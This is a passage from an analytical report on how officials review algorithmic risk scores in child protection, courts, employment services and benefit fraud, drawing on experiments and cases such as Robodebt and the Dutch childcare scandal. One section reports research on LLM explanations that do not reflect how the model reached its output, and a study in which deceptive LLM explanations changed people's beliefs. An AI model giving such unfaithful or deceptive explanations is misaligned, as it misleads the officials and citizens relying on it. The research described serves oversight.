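| Accurate decisions, staff with the score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

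The main finding held on the corrected data. The software alone would have produced a gap of 17.9 percentage points between Black and white children, compared with 7.1 points when staff decided with its help.

However, the gap had been 7.8 points before the score existed. Staff kept the software from widening the disparity, but there is little sign in the data that staff and software together narrowed it. The comparison with "software alone" also depends on a rule that the county never used. The percentages match the share of children whom the tool labelled high risk, so the rule seems to have been to investigate all of them. Under that rule, the county would have investigated about 59% of these Black and white children, whereas staff investigated about 47%. A county with a fixed number of investigators would have needed a higher threshold, and the gap might then have been different.

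The software appeared 4.5 points more accurate than the staff in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. They add that accuracy was measured by how well staff predicted the same outcome as the score, but staff were trying to decide which families needed an investigation, so they were judged on "a game they are not actually playing". An investigation can also lead to a child's removal, which then makes the high score look correct.

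### A trial that measured harm to children

In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) avoided some of these problems by looking at hospital records instead of agreement with the score. Their randomised trial followed 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. They were free to ignore it.

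Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, about 34 fewer per 1,000 children. That estimate alone is uncertain (p = 0.068), but a combined index of six signs of harm also improved, and the improvement held in most further checks. Repeat reports and removals from home did not clearly change, though the trial was too small to detect even fairly large effects on removals.

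The teams got these results even though the tool barely changed how often they investigated families at any score level. Many high-scoring families had recently been investigated, so another visit might have achieved little. Grimon and Mills found that using the tool changed what the teams discussed, although their rate of agreement with it would have suggested that they ignored it. In their notes, the teams focused more on things like family structure and recent changes at home, perhaps because the score spared them from piecing together the family's history.

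The trial also suggests that the tool reduced needless investigations of Black children with low scores, but only 170 children in the sample were Black. The law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the software decided alone. Random assignment therefore compared only staff with and without the score, and the claim that staff with the score did better than the score would have done by itself depends on modelling.

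### Judges and risk scores

The evidence from courts is less encouraging. Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Megan Stevenson found that judges released more defendants at first but had mostly returned to their old habits within a few years. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Alex Albright, who studied the state's bail decisions, attributes a growing racial gap in detention partly to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more closely. A statewide disparity can therefore grow even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

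Anyone who wants to know whether a judge was right runs into a basic difficulty. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. A randomised trial gets round part of this. Suppose a court randomly splits 2,000 defendants into two equal groups, and the judge sees a risk score only for the second (the figures are invented):

| | Released, no new offence | Released, new offence | Detained |
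|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 560 | 140 | 300 |
| With the score | 570 | 150 | 280 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would commit no offence if released. Ten more of these people were released in the second group, so ten fewer must have been detained needlessly, although nobody can identify them. The judge also released ten more people in that group who went on to offend, so the score made the judge more lenient but no more accurate.

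Imai and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), they describe it as the first real-world randomised trial of such scores that they know of. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the scores and a recommendation before making the first release decision. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Imai and colleagues found that this did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. But the trial tested only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, so it can't show how judges in general respond.

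Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that a minority of judges improve outcomes when they override a risk score, while most do not. This helps explain why the literature contains both warnings about overrides and defences of them. Grimon and Mills cite an earlier version of the same work once as evidence of questionable overrides and once as evidence that experts can partly correct an algorithm's bias.

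An average can hide a minority of officials who override well. In a hypothetical office of ten housing-benefit officials with equal caseloads, nine override 40% of wrong flags and 45% of correct ones. The tenth overrides 70% of wrong flags and 10% of correct ones. The office averages are 43% and 41.5%, about what guessing would produce. If the office took away everyone's power to override, it would lose the tenth official's corrections. But it should check that official's record on later cases before drawing conclusions, because in any group somebody will do well by luck.

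Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also found large gaps in knowledge of how responses vary between judges. Courts that buy a score to change their decisions may overestimate its influence, as may critics who fear that judges will simply obey it.

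### Knowing something the recommender doesn't

Lee and colleagues report that Sele and Chugunova found people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. This is nearly the reverse of what happened in Allegheny County, and the source of the errors may explain the difference. The county's software had failed to retrieve facts that staff could still look up. With an ordinary prediction error, there are no missing facts to look up. If a case is hard to predict from the available facts, a person with the same facts will probably find it hard too, and will have no firm view of their own to compare with the recommendation.

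A reviewer needs relevant information that the recommender lacks. The Colorado teams had the details of the latest allegation, while the score summarised only the family's past. At Georgia State University, according to a study that Lee and colleagues cite, advisers plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked in about two-thirds of the cases where they stepped in to help a student. In pretrial cases, *Triage Score* (2026), which draws on a randomised trial in Utah, mentions defendants who need a psychiatric evaluation or treatment for drug withdrawal. A judge may have good reason to hold such a person whatever the risk score.

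Extra information can also make decisions worse. Participants knew El Amrani's surname, which the score did not include and which had no bearing on her teaching. The housing-benefit office should want its officials to use the cleaner's bank statements but not her accent on the phone. An official who overrides a flag could cite the fact that justified the override, so that a colleague can judge whether it was relevant.

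### Whether an error shows in the file

Reviewers are much more likely to catch errors that leave visible evidence. In the teacher experiments, the contradictory assessment appeared right beside the score, and most people acted on it. Most public-sector scores, however, predict something that hasn't happened yet, such as whether a defendant will miss a hearing, so a reviewer can't check them against the outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast these predictions with diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in an aircraft or a tumour on a scan, where there is already a fact to discover.

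Both kinds of error occur in the housing-benefit office. If a clerk types an income of £18,000 as £81,000, a reviewing official can catch the mistake by checking the payslip. But the official could not tell from the cleaner's file that her 20 points for self-employment only reflect where past investigators looked.

Even a visible fault may not be enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see that the recommender gave men a higher grade for being men, and its advice still moved their choices. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. (Whether a different explanation on the screen would have helped is a separate question.)

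The direction of the error may also matter. Allegheny staff corrected scores that were too low more readily than scores that were too high, perhaps because people remember the cases in which a child was harmed after a report. By contrast, an older study of sentencing in Maryland, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, examined clerical mistakes that produced the wrong recommended sentence for a violent offence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too severe but followed those that were too lenient. An office that reports a single catch rate would miss these differences.

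### Whether anyone learns the outcome

The professionals also complained that they never found out whether their choices, or the recommender's, had been right. Public officials often have a similar problem, except that they hear about their lenient mistakes and not their strict ones. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant will hear about the next arrest, but a judge who detains a harmless one gets no sign of the mistake. If a housing-benefit official refuses an honest applicant who doesn't appeal, the refusal looks correct. Officials with this experience would learn to be stricter than the evidence warrants.

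Allegheny's staff had learned to read family records before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start the job with the score already in place will be able to spot its mistakes. Their study covers only the first 17 months after the launch, so it can't show whether they will. Feedback on real cases might also arrive too late to teach them. An office that wants to keep the skill could have new staff decide some closed cases without the score and then show them what a full investigation found.

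### What counts as a correct decision

Some apparent errors by officials are disagreements about the aim of the decision. In Virginia, judges gave young defendants shorter sentences than their risk scores suggested, according to research by Stevenson and Doleac that Lee and colleagues summarise. Young people do reoffend more often, so these overrides would count as mistakes in a study of predictive accuracy. But the judges may have believed that youth makes a person less blameworthy, a common sentencing principle that has nothing to do with prediction.

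Agencies that distribute help face a similar problem. Pokharel and colleagues describe a caseworker with one place in supported housing and two households that want it. The official rule gives the place to the household in greater need, but the other might benefit more. If the needier household's chance of stable housing would rise from 20% to 30% and the other's from 40% to 70%, an override in favour of the second departs from the rule but adds 20 percentage points of benefit. The Colorado teams may have reasoned this way when they passed over high-risk families they had recently investigated.

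An office therefore has to decide which aims its officials may pursue before it can count their overrides as good or bad. An official who clears the cleaner because the tax record is two years out of date has caught an error. Another official might find that she did understate her income, but pay her in full because she would otherwise lose her home. That decision might be humane and even lawful under a hardship rule, but the flag was correct, so the office should count the override separately from the errors that review has caught.

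## Choosing what explanation the reviewing official sees

Officials are more likely to catch an error when they can see the evidence against it, so what an office displays beside a flag matters. It can show the score alone, or add reasons, past cases or documents. In several experiments, people liked the explanations meant to help them judge, but judged no better with them and sometimes worse.

### Seven displays for one application

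Most of the self-employed cleaner's 65 points came from an income mismatch and a recent move. Suppose the data behind both are wrong. Her form gives her income as £17,000 and the tax record shows £20,000, but the tax record is two years old. The move recorded in March was only a clerk correcting her flat number. With correct data, she would have only the 20 points for self-employment and would not be flagged.

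| Display | Example | What it could help the official notice | What the official could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | "65" | A high score on a file that looks ordinary | Which facts to check |
| List of reasons | "Income mismatch, self-employed, recent move" | The false move, after asking the cleaner | Which reason counted most |
| Feature attributions | "Mismatch 30, self-employed 20, move 15" | The false move, and which fact to check first | The age of the tax record |
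| Counterfactual | "With a matching income: 35, no flag" | A doubtful income figure | The false move |
| Similar past cases | "Of the five closest cases, two contained errors" | That flags like this are often wrong | Mistakes in the cleaner's own data |
| Known weaknesses | "Tax figures can be two years old. Six in ten flags are wrong." | The outdated tax record | A one-off clerical mistake |
| Links to documents | The tax record and the register entry | Both mistakes, after opening the documents | Facts that no document contains |

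The counterfactual leaves out the move because correcting the move alone would not have removed the flag. Similar cases have a less obvious fault. The software searches for people whose records resemble the cleaner's, including the move that never happened, so it retrieves people who really did move house.

Stating the system's known weaknesses is the most direct way to tell the official how often its flags are wrong, but people easily ignore general warnings. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, hiring and banking professionals knew when their recommender discriminated, but they followed it as much as others followed the fair one.

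Links to documents are quick to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Helena Vasconcelos says that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it is simpler than the task. In an experiment she describes, people could check an AI's summary of a passage by reading the passage or by working through the AI's explanation. Both took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. An official can read the date on a tax record in seconds, but deciding whether 15 contributions from a model like Amsterdam's add up to a suspicious case could take as long as reviewing the application from scratch.

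The seven displays help the official check whether a fact about the cleaner is right, but not whether self-employment should add 20 points. Those points may only reflect where past investigators looked, and finding that out takes a comparison of many cases. The official would also have to ask the cleaner to learn that she lost a client last winter. Nor can anything on the screen for a flagged application correct errors in applications that the recommender passed.

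### Police officers and job counsellors

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'*, gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether the recommendation matched the officers' intuitive judgement and whether it included an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition. The explanations had no detectable effect on trust, though an experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect.

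Officers like these will reject a wrong recommendation when their intuition is right, but they will also reject a correct one that challenges a prejudice. No explanation in the experiment changed that. Selten and colleagues are therefore hopeful that officers' discretion can guard against faulty software, but less hopeful that fair software can correct officers' prejudices.

Trust is also an incomplete measure, because a good explanation might raise trust in correct recommendations and lower it in wrong ones, leaving the average unchanged. To detect this effect, researchers have to include recommendations they know are wrong.

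*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on government decisions. Participants decided without software, with suggestions from business rules (explicit if-then rules that a person can trace), or with suggestions from machine learning. Explanations combined with experience helped them detect wrong suggestions, but even experienced participants missed some. Janssen and colleagues conclude that being able to understand and trace a decision is not enough to prevent mistakes. This is the most encouraging of the public-sector results, but an office can't assume that the same explanations would help a newly hired official as much.

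*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at Portugal's public employment service. Counsellors used a model that predicted jobseekers' risk of long-term unemployment, and some also saw SHAP values explaining the predictions. Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included an input about which they held a conflicting belief.

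Suppose a counsellor believes that older jobseekers do well because employers value experience, but the explanation lists age as a reason for high risk. She starts to think about whether age really causes unemployment and pays less attention to the jobseeker's qualifications and the length of earlier spells out of work, which may matter more. Wan and colleagues use the term causal overattribution for giving one input too much weight as a cause because the explanation listed it.

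Offices most want explanations when the official disagrees with the recommendation. In such cases, the Dutch officers stuck to their intuition and the Portuguese counsellors got distracted. Neither study tested links to documents, which might work better because they let the official settle a disputed fact instead of disputing the model's explanation of what causes unemployment.

### What Estonian consultants asked for

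Estonia's OTT tool shows employment consultants and case managers a client's predicted chance of getting a job and the factors behind it, but they don't always understand what those factors mean. Weitz and colleagues spent a day with five of these users, all from one department, and had them design better explanations on paper. One said she would not use a prediction in a client meeting if she couldn't explain the reasons for it.

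Both groups chose short written explanations over charts because their case software already showed plenty of charts. They wanted the text to appear only when they clicked on a factor. They also asked for suggestions, such as getting a driving licence, and wanted to copy text into a client's action plan with one click. They wanted to be able to report when OTT lacked information about a client.

That last request could help catch errors. If the housing-benefit screen had a "this fact is wrong" button beside the cleaner's house move, an official could correct the record and have the software recalculate the score. The correction would also help anyone who used the record later.

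The other requests need more caution. The participants wrote two sample explanations for a client in a rural area without a driving licence. One noted that, statistically, people in this situation are less likely to find work. The other gave the cause as having fewer workplaces within reach. This may well be true, but a random forest contains only patterns in past records, not causes. If people without licences also tend to have health problems, driving lessons may help much less than the second explanation implies.

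Participants thought OTT worked well, partly because its results mostly agreed with their own views. Judging a tool by this agreement resembles the pattern among the Dutch officers, and it gives a consultant little reason to question a prediction that confirms a mistaken view. The workshop was a good way to learn what staff find usable, but it did not test whether the new designs would improve decisions.

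### Recruiters and shift planners

People can like an explanation and still misread it. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), Kalff and Simbeck showed 410 human-resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants. Each manager saw a plain version first, then one of three versions with explanations: a list of important features without weights, "what if" counterfactuals, or the general criteria behind the ranking. They rated each version and judged five factual statements about what it showed, with "you can't tell" as a possible answer.

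Average ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points with every type of explanation. Scores on the five statements mostly did not. The table gives the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation appeared, by how well managers said they understood AI:

| Explanation | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
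| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

The ranking criteria lowered scores at every level of AI knowledge, while counterfactuals clearly lowered them only among managers with little. The one large improvement, from 1.98 to 3.35, may partly be a return to normal, because the group that improved started unusually low.

Nobody saw the plain version twice, so the experiment can't rule out that fatigue lowered some of the second scores. But fatigue can't easily explain why scores differed so much between the three versions. Some of the lost points may come from managers who read an explanation and stopped answering "you can't tell" when that was still correct. The experiment measured understanding, not hiring decisions, but an official who misreads the explanation is poorly placed to judge the flag.

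*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study how people use software for planning nurses' shifts. Participants welcomed explanations of the software's advice, but accepted about as much of it as before and were no more confident. They looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which was what they needed to check. In a benefit office, this would mean reading about the income mismatch instead of the bank statements. An office could reduce the risk by putting the document next to the explanation, so that reading one leads to the other.

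### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write the kind of short text that the Estonian consultants asked for, and tailor it to each case. The best-known experiment on the effects of such text is reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In it, 228 people screened 48 social innovation proposals submitted to a competition. According to Harvard D3, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were not. One group worked without AI, another saw a pass-or-reject recommendation from GPT-4, and a third saw the same recommendation with written reasons.

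Lane and colleagues found that across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely than screeners without it to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Screeners who saw the AI's reasons followed its recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendation, but their decisions were no better. Persuasive and consistent reasons led to this agreement.

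A newer version of the paper is less favorable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that bare recommendations improved decisions while recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person spots a wrong recommendation and rejects it. Screeners turned down more proposals that a panel of experts would have advanced. The 2025 version had reported that both AI groups did better than people working alone, so the two versions differ on whether a recommendation with reasons is better than no AI. In both versions, adding reasons was no improvement over the recommendation alone.

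*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, from the consultancy Okoone, reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI in both groups that saw its recommendations, against 54% among people who never saw them. If those figures are right, written reasons changed overall agreement very little, and the harm came mainly from wrong rejections. This matters to a benefit office because a flag resembles a recommendation to reject. A persuasive paragraph about the cleaner's income would make a wrong flag harder to clear, and an office that tracked only how often officials agree with flags might see no change.

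*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier account of the experiment, offers some support for written reasons. Mouse tracking showed that screeners who engaged more deeply with recommendations to fail a proposal on objective criteria overrode them more often, especially when the recommendations came with reasons. But the experiment did not randomize how deeply screeners engaged. Screeners who already doubted a recommendation probably spent longer on it, so their doubts may have caused both the attention and the override.

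GPT-4 is now an old model, and screeners of innovations owe applicants less than benefit officials do, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment that varied how persuasive the generated reasons were. No version made people meaningfully more accurate than the prediction alone did. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions slowed responses and made people worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

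Explanations can also persuade people of false claims. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. An official who reads a model's convincing case for a mistaken flag is in much the same position as the study's participants, even though public bodies wouldn't deliberately request deceptive reasons.

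### Why fluent reasons can be unrelated to the result

A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time, each selected to fit the text so far. Suppose it processes the cleaner's file and outputs "investigate". If the official then asks why, the model generates an explanation that fits the file, the question and that output. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation describes the calculation that produced "investigate". Developers also train these models on answers that people rate highly, and people may rate a convincing explanation highly without knowing whether it is accurate.

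Asking the model for its reasons before its recommendation doesn't solve the problem, because it might have made the same recommendation after giving quite different reasons.

An analyst can test the model's stated reasons by editing the file. If the reasons include the income mismatch, the analyst removes the mismatch and runs the model again several times. If the recommendation stays the same, the mismatch wasn't necessary to produce it. The analyst can also change a detail that isn't in the stated reasons, such as the cleaner's surname. If that changes the recommendation, the reasons left out something that affected it.

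The explanation is easier for the office to check if the points table produces the score and the language model only turns the points into sentences. Software can then check every number against the table. It is much harder to detect causes that the model has added, such as when it turns "30 points for an income mismatch" into "the applicant appears to be hiding earnings". Staff could instead write fixed sentences in advance, such as "The stated income is 15% below the tax record of [year]". These would be duller, but the office would know exactly what they meant.

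Language models may be more useful for finding passages in a long file, because an official can open the passage and check it. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested this at a large Canadian child-welfare agency. They used Llama 3.1, run on local computers to protect the data, to identify case notes relevant to a family's goals. The tools could signal progress and gaps in the work, but missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, which were the cases where practitioners wanted help. An official who reads only the selected passages would miss the same developments, so the rest of the file should be easy to open.

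### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

An office can also change the order in which officials see information. Designers call steps that make people think before they accept a recommendation, such as recording their own decision first, "cognitive forcing." According to *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), something like this is needed because simply giving a recommendation assumes that people will consider it carefully, while in practice experts tend to rely on their own expertise and novices tend to rely too much on the tool.

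*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in experiments at Harvard, steps that force people to think were most helpful to those already inclined to reason things through. The article also warns that in routine decisions people typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even if the effort improves their choices. Benefit officials can't abandon their office's software, but they can get past such a step by typing a stock phrase like "looks suspicious" in the box.

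Hiding the recommendation until officials record a first judgement does not work if the queue contains only flagged cases, because officials then know that every file was flagged. The housing-benefit office would have to mix in unflagged applications, such as the random 500 that it should review anyway. Two-thirds of the 1,500 files would still be flagged, but officials would not know which ones. If recording a first judgement took an extra ten minutes per file, the office would need 250 more hours a year.

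Deciding first also can't help when the official makes the same mistake as the recommender. Suppose that officials working unaided would suspect 150 of the 600 wrongly flagged applicants. For those 150, the flag would confirm the officials' suspicion, and the Dutch police experiment suggests that they would readily accept it. For the other 450, officials would have recorded a contrary judgement before they saw the flag. They might still change their minds, but they would have to do so knowingly.

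### Asking for reasons to agree

Many systems make it harder to disagree with them than to agree. Allegheny County, for example, required a supervisor's approval to override its "mandatory" label. If accepting a flag takes one click and overriding it takes a form, a tired official has an incentive to accept the flag regardless of the applicant's circumstances.

The office could ask for a reason either way. If officials accepted 400 flags a year and spent three minutes on each reason, this would take 20 hours. Selten and colleagues and Lane and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so its effect on the catch rate is unknown. Its main weakness is that officials could copy the reason from the screen, and the one-click transfer that the Estonian consultants wanted for action plans would make copying effortless. It would be better to require the official to name a document that supports the flag.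 In the cleaner's case, the official would have to open the tax record to do so, and would probably see its date.

### Showing evidence against the flag

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* proposes a larger change, which it calls hypothesis-driven decision support. The software presents evidence for and against each possible decision for the person to weigh, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject.

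*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared this approach with two others in a task about house prices. Participants who received a recommendation often used details of the house to check it. One overrode a prediction because the model seemed not to account for the age of a very old house. A second group saw an explanation without a recommendation, and often relied on the details of the house instead. Participants who saw evidence for and against each possible answer used the evidence more often than either of the other groups. But in some cases where the evidence favored the wrong answer, many followed it and got the answer wrong, even though they had seen no recommendation.

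Okoone reports that the innovation experiment's researchers suggest testing a milder version, in which the software still makes a recommendation but gives reasons on both sides. This would at least give the official a starting point for disagreeing, though it would also mean more to read.

The housing-benefit office would have trouble producing such evidence from its points table, because the table only adds points. Every attribution it can display for the cleaner is a reason to suspect her. The office would have to find evidence in her favour elsewhere, for example in six years of correct claims or in bank statements that match her form. Staff would also have to decide which facts count in an applicant's favour. A long record of correct claims would help the cleaner but not an equally honest person applying for the first time, so officials should not treat a lack of favourable evidence as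 a sign of guilt.

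## Giving reviewers the time, authority and incentive to disagree

An official who sees that the cleaner's tax record is two years old has the evidence to clear her. The official may still uphold the flag if there are forty more to close that afternoon, or if a manager questions every override but never an acceptance. A better display would not fix either problem, because both depend on staffing, rules and targets.

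### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. She must have the power to make a relevant difference, know enough about the situation to use that power, be able to choose a course of action and follow through with it, and want to do the job properly. For the housing-benefit office, each condition becomes a question:

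| Condition | Question for the office | Sign that the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can the official stop a wrong refusal before it affects the applicant? | The letter goes out before she opens the file |
| Epistemic access | Could she recognise a wrong flag, and does she know what to do about it? | She sees a score but no documents |
| Self-control | Can she stay attentive and carry out her own decision? | She is on her eightieth similar file of the day |
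| Fitting intentions | Does she want to find errors, and does the office want her to? | Her appraisal counts only closed files |

Sterz and colleagues treat all four conditions as matters of degree and deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. This makes the conditions poor at predicting whether a review will work, because after any failure somebody can say that the official didn't know enough. The conditions are more useful for finding out what to fix, because a training course won't help an official who already knows the flag is wrong but isn't allowed to reject it.

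The conditions can also conflict with an official's other duties. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must both correct unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct a ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she can't do both. A benefit official who reviews flags and has a target for recovered money is in a similar position.

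### What fits into three minutes

The office's 1,000 flags a year take about 333 hours to review at 20 minutes each, or 50 hours at three minutes each. An official with 1,500 hours a year for casework would spend 22% of that time on the longer reviews, or 3% on the shorter ones.

In three minutes the reviewer can read the reasons for the flag, open one document and compare a figure or a date. She might notice how old the cleaner's tax record is, if that is the document she opens. In 20 minutes she could also look through the bank statements, check why the register shows a house move, and phone the cleaner to ask about her income. Neither is enough time to write to an employer and read the reply.

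Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how many more errors officials catch. Suppose they reject 30% of the 600 wrong flags when each review takes three minutes and 80% when it takes 20 (both rates are invented). The longer reviews would take 283 more hours and clear 300 more people, or just under an hour per additional person. But if most of the errors could not be detected from the file, the catch rate might rise only to 35%. Each additional person cleared would then take more than nine hours of work, and the office would do better to correct the recommender.

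The 20-minute average shouldn't become a limit. If 700 of the flags are simple and take ten minutes each, the same 333 hours leave about 43 minutes for each of the other 300. The flags will also arrive unevenly. A week with 60 flags needs 20 hours, and an official who has only ten hours will either halve the time per file or leave some applicants waiting. The office should decide in advance which it prefers, because otherwise the official will probably make that choice alone and read faster.

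### Polish staff who rarely used their power

Poland's profiling system sorted jobseekers into three profiles that determined what help they could get, though caseworkers could overrule it. It used 24 questions, 16 of which a caseworker answered during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. Job centres had little to offer people in the third profile, who made up 33% of jobseekers, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. They also had no right of appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Their main hope of correcting a mistake was therefore a caseworker willing to change the profile.

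AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that staff changed just under 1% of profiles. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) gives a later figure of below 4%. Most staff didn't have time to consider the results in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. They also had to justify changing a profile, but not accepting one.

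Satisfaction with the software is an unlikely explanation. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Some caseworkers entered answers that would produce the profile they wanted. These cases would have looked like agreement with the software, so the official figures probably understate how often staff disagreed. The workaround may have helped individual jobseekers, but it also put false answers in the records.

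It was also unclear what counted as a wrong profile. The law called for help "appropriate" to a person's needs, but the labour ministry, partly for budgetary reasons, had adjusted the scoring to place about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. A caseworker who saw that a jobseeker in the third profile needed training might still not know whether the profile was a mistake or a result of rationing. If staff had changed profiles often, they would have upset the planned division of money.

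Staff lacked causal power, but only in some offices. Sterz and colleagues distinguish fake options, such as a stop button that doesn't work, from options that are real but unattractive. Staff had only a fake option where managers forbade changes, as EDPS found that some did. Elsewhere the option was real, but using it took time staff didn't have and could get them into trouble. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, traces frontline oversight to four kinds of factors: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training individual caseworkers would have addressed only a small part of the problem.

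### Dutch officials who didn't know the reason

Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that, in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the officials who checked flagged claims received no information about why the tax authority's risk model had given a claim a high score.

An official who knows only that a file is suspicious has to search all of it, and a long enough search will find a small fault, such as a missing signature, in almost any family's paperwork. The official can't tell whether the fault is related to the score, but it seems to confirm the suspicion. The tax authority often treated such faults as grounds for reclaiming the whole benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

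Officials who saw only a score also could not tell that the model used nationality. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data, including its use in the model. An official who had seen "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons for a flag could have objected, but the strict repayment rules would still have limited what she could do for the family.

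### Spanish police who kept the risk level

Spanish police use VioGén software to assess the risk of further violence against women who have reported a partner or former partner. The EDPS cites an external audit that found officers followed the software's recommendation in 95% of cases. If one risk level in ten was wrong, officers left at least half of those errors uncorrected, but if the software was nearly always right, careful officers would also have agreed with it this often.

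If one of the conditions was missing, it was most likely self-control. Sterz and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", in which people who work with a reliable system gradually stop checking it because nothing bad happens when they skip a check. An officer in this state has the power to change the level and could find the relevant facts, but no longer looks for them. Exhaustion or a very monotonous task can have the same effect, even on a conscientious person.

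Officers may also not have known what to do with the result. Police and judges in the Basque Country use a different tool for the same kind of violence, and EDPS reports that many of them lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them in their decisions. Officers who don't understand the score need instruction, rather than the shorter sessions or more varied work needed by those who have stopped checking.

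### Australian staff with targets for debt notices

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income benefit recipients reported with their tax records. People reported income every fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year, so the software spread the yearly amount evenly across the fortnights. A person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she correctly reported no income. The scheme would treat her as having hidden income while she was on benefits.

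Staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. If the target were 30 notices in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or 15 minutes each (the scheme's own targets may have differed), an employee who spent an hour checking one debt would finish 27. If she found that the debt was wrong and cancelled debts didn't count, her total would fall to 26, even though she had done better work.

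EDPS uses Robodebt as its example of reviewers who lacked fitting intentions. It argues that staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the software, but management's priorities kept them from protecting claimants. This is persuasive, but it may overstate how much power staff had. The averaging method itself was the problem, and an employee who cancelled one debt couldn't stop the software from calculating the next one in the same way. Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Staff would have needed a way to report problems with the method as well as individual mistakes, and a manager with the authority to suspend the method.

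### The unequal risk of overriding

An official is much more likely to get into trouble for rejecting a correct flag than for accepting a wrong one. If she clears an applicant who later turns out to have concealed income, the file shows that she ignored the software's warning. If she wrongly refuses an applicant, she has at least followed the recommendation, and the mistake often goes unnoticed. EDPS lists fear of the consequences among the reasons operators don't override the software.

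Suppose that the office discovers half of its officials' mistaken overrides but only one in 20 of their mistaken acceptances, and that the reprimand is the same for both. An official who wants only to avoid a reprimand will override when

chance that the flag is wrong > 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91

The reviewer would have to be 91% sure that a flag is wrong before overriding it. Six in ten of this office's flags are wrong, so without further evidence she would accept an ordinary flag even though it is probably wrong. Real officials also care about applicants, which should lower that threshold, but acting on that concern means going against their own interest.

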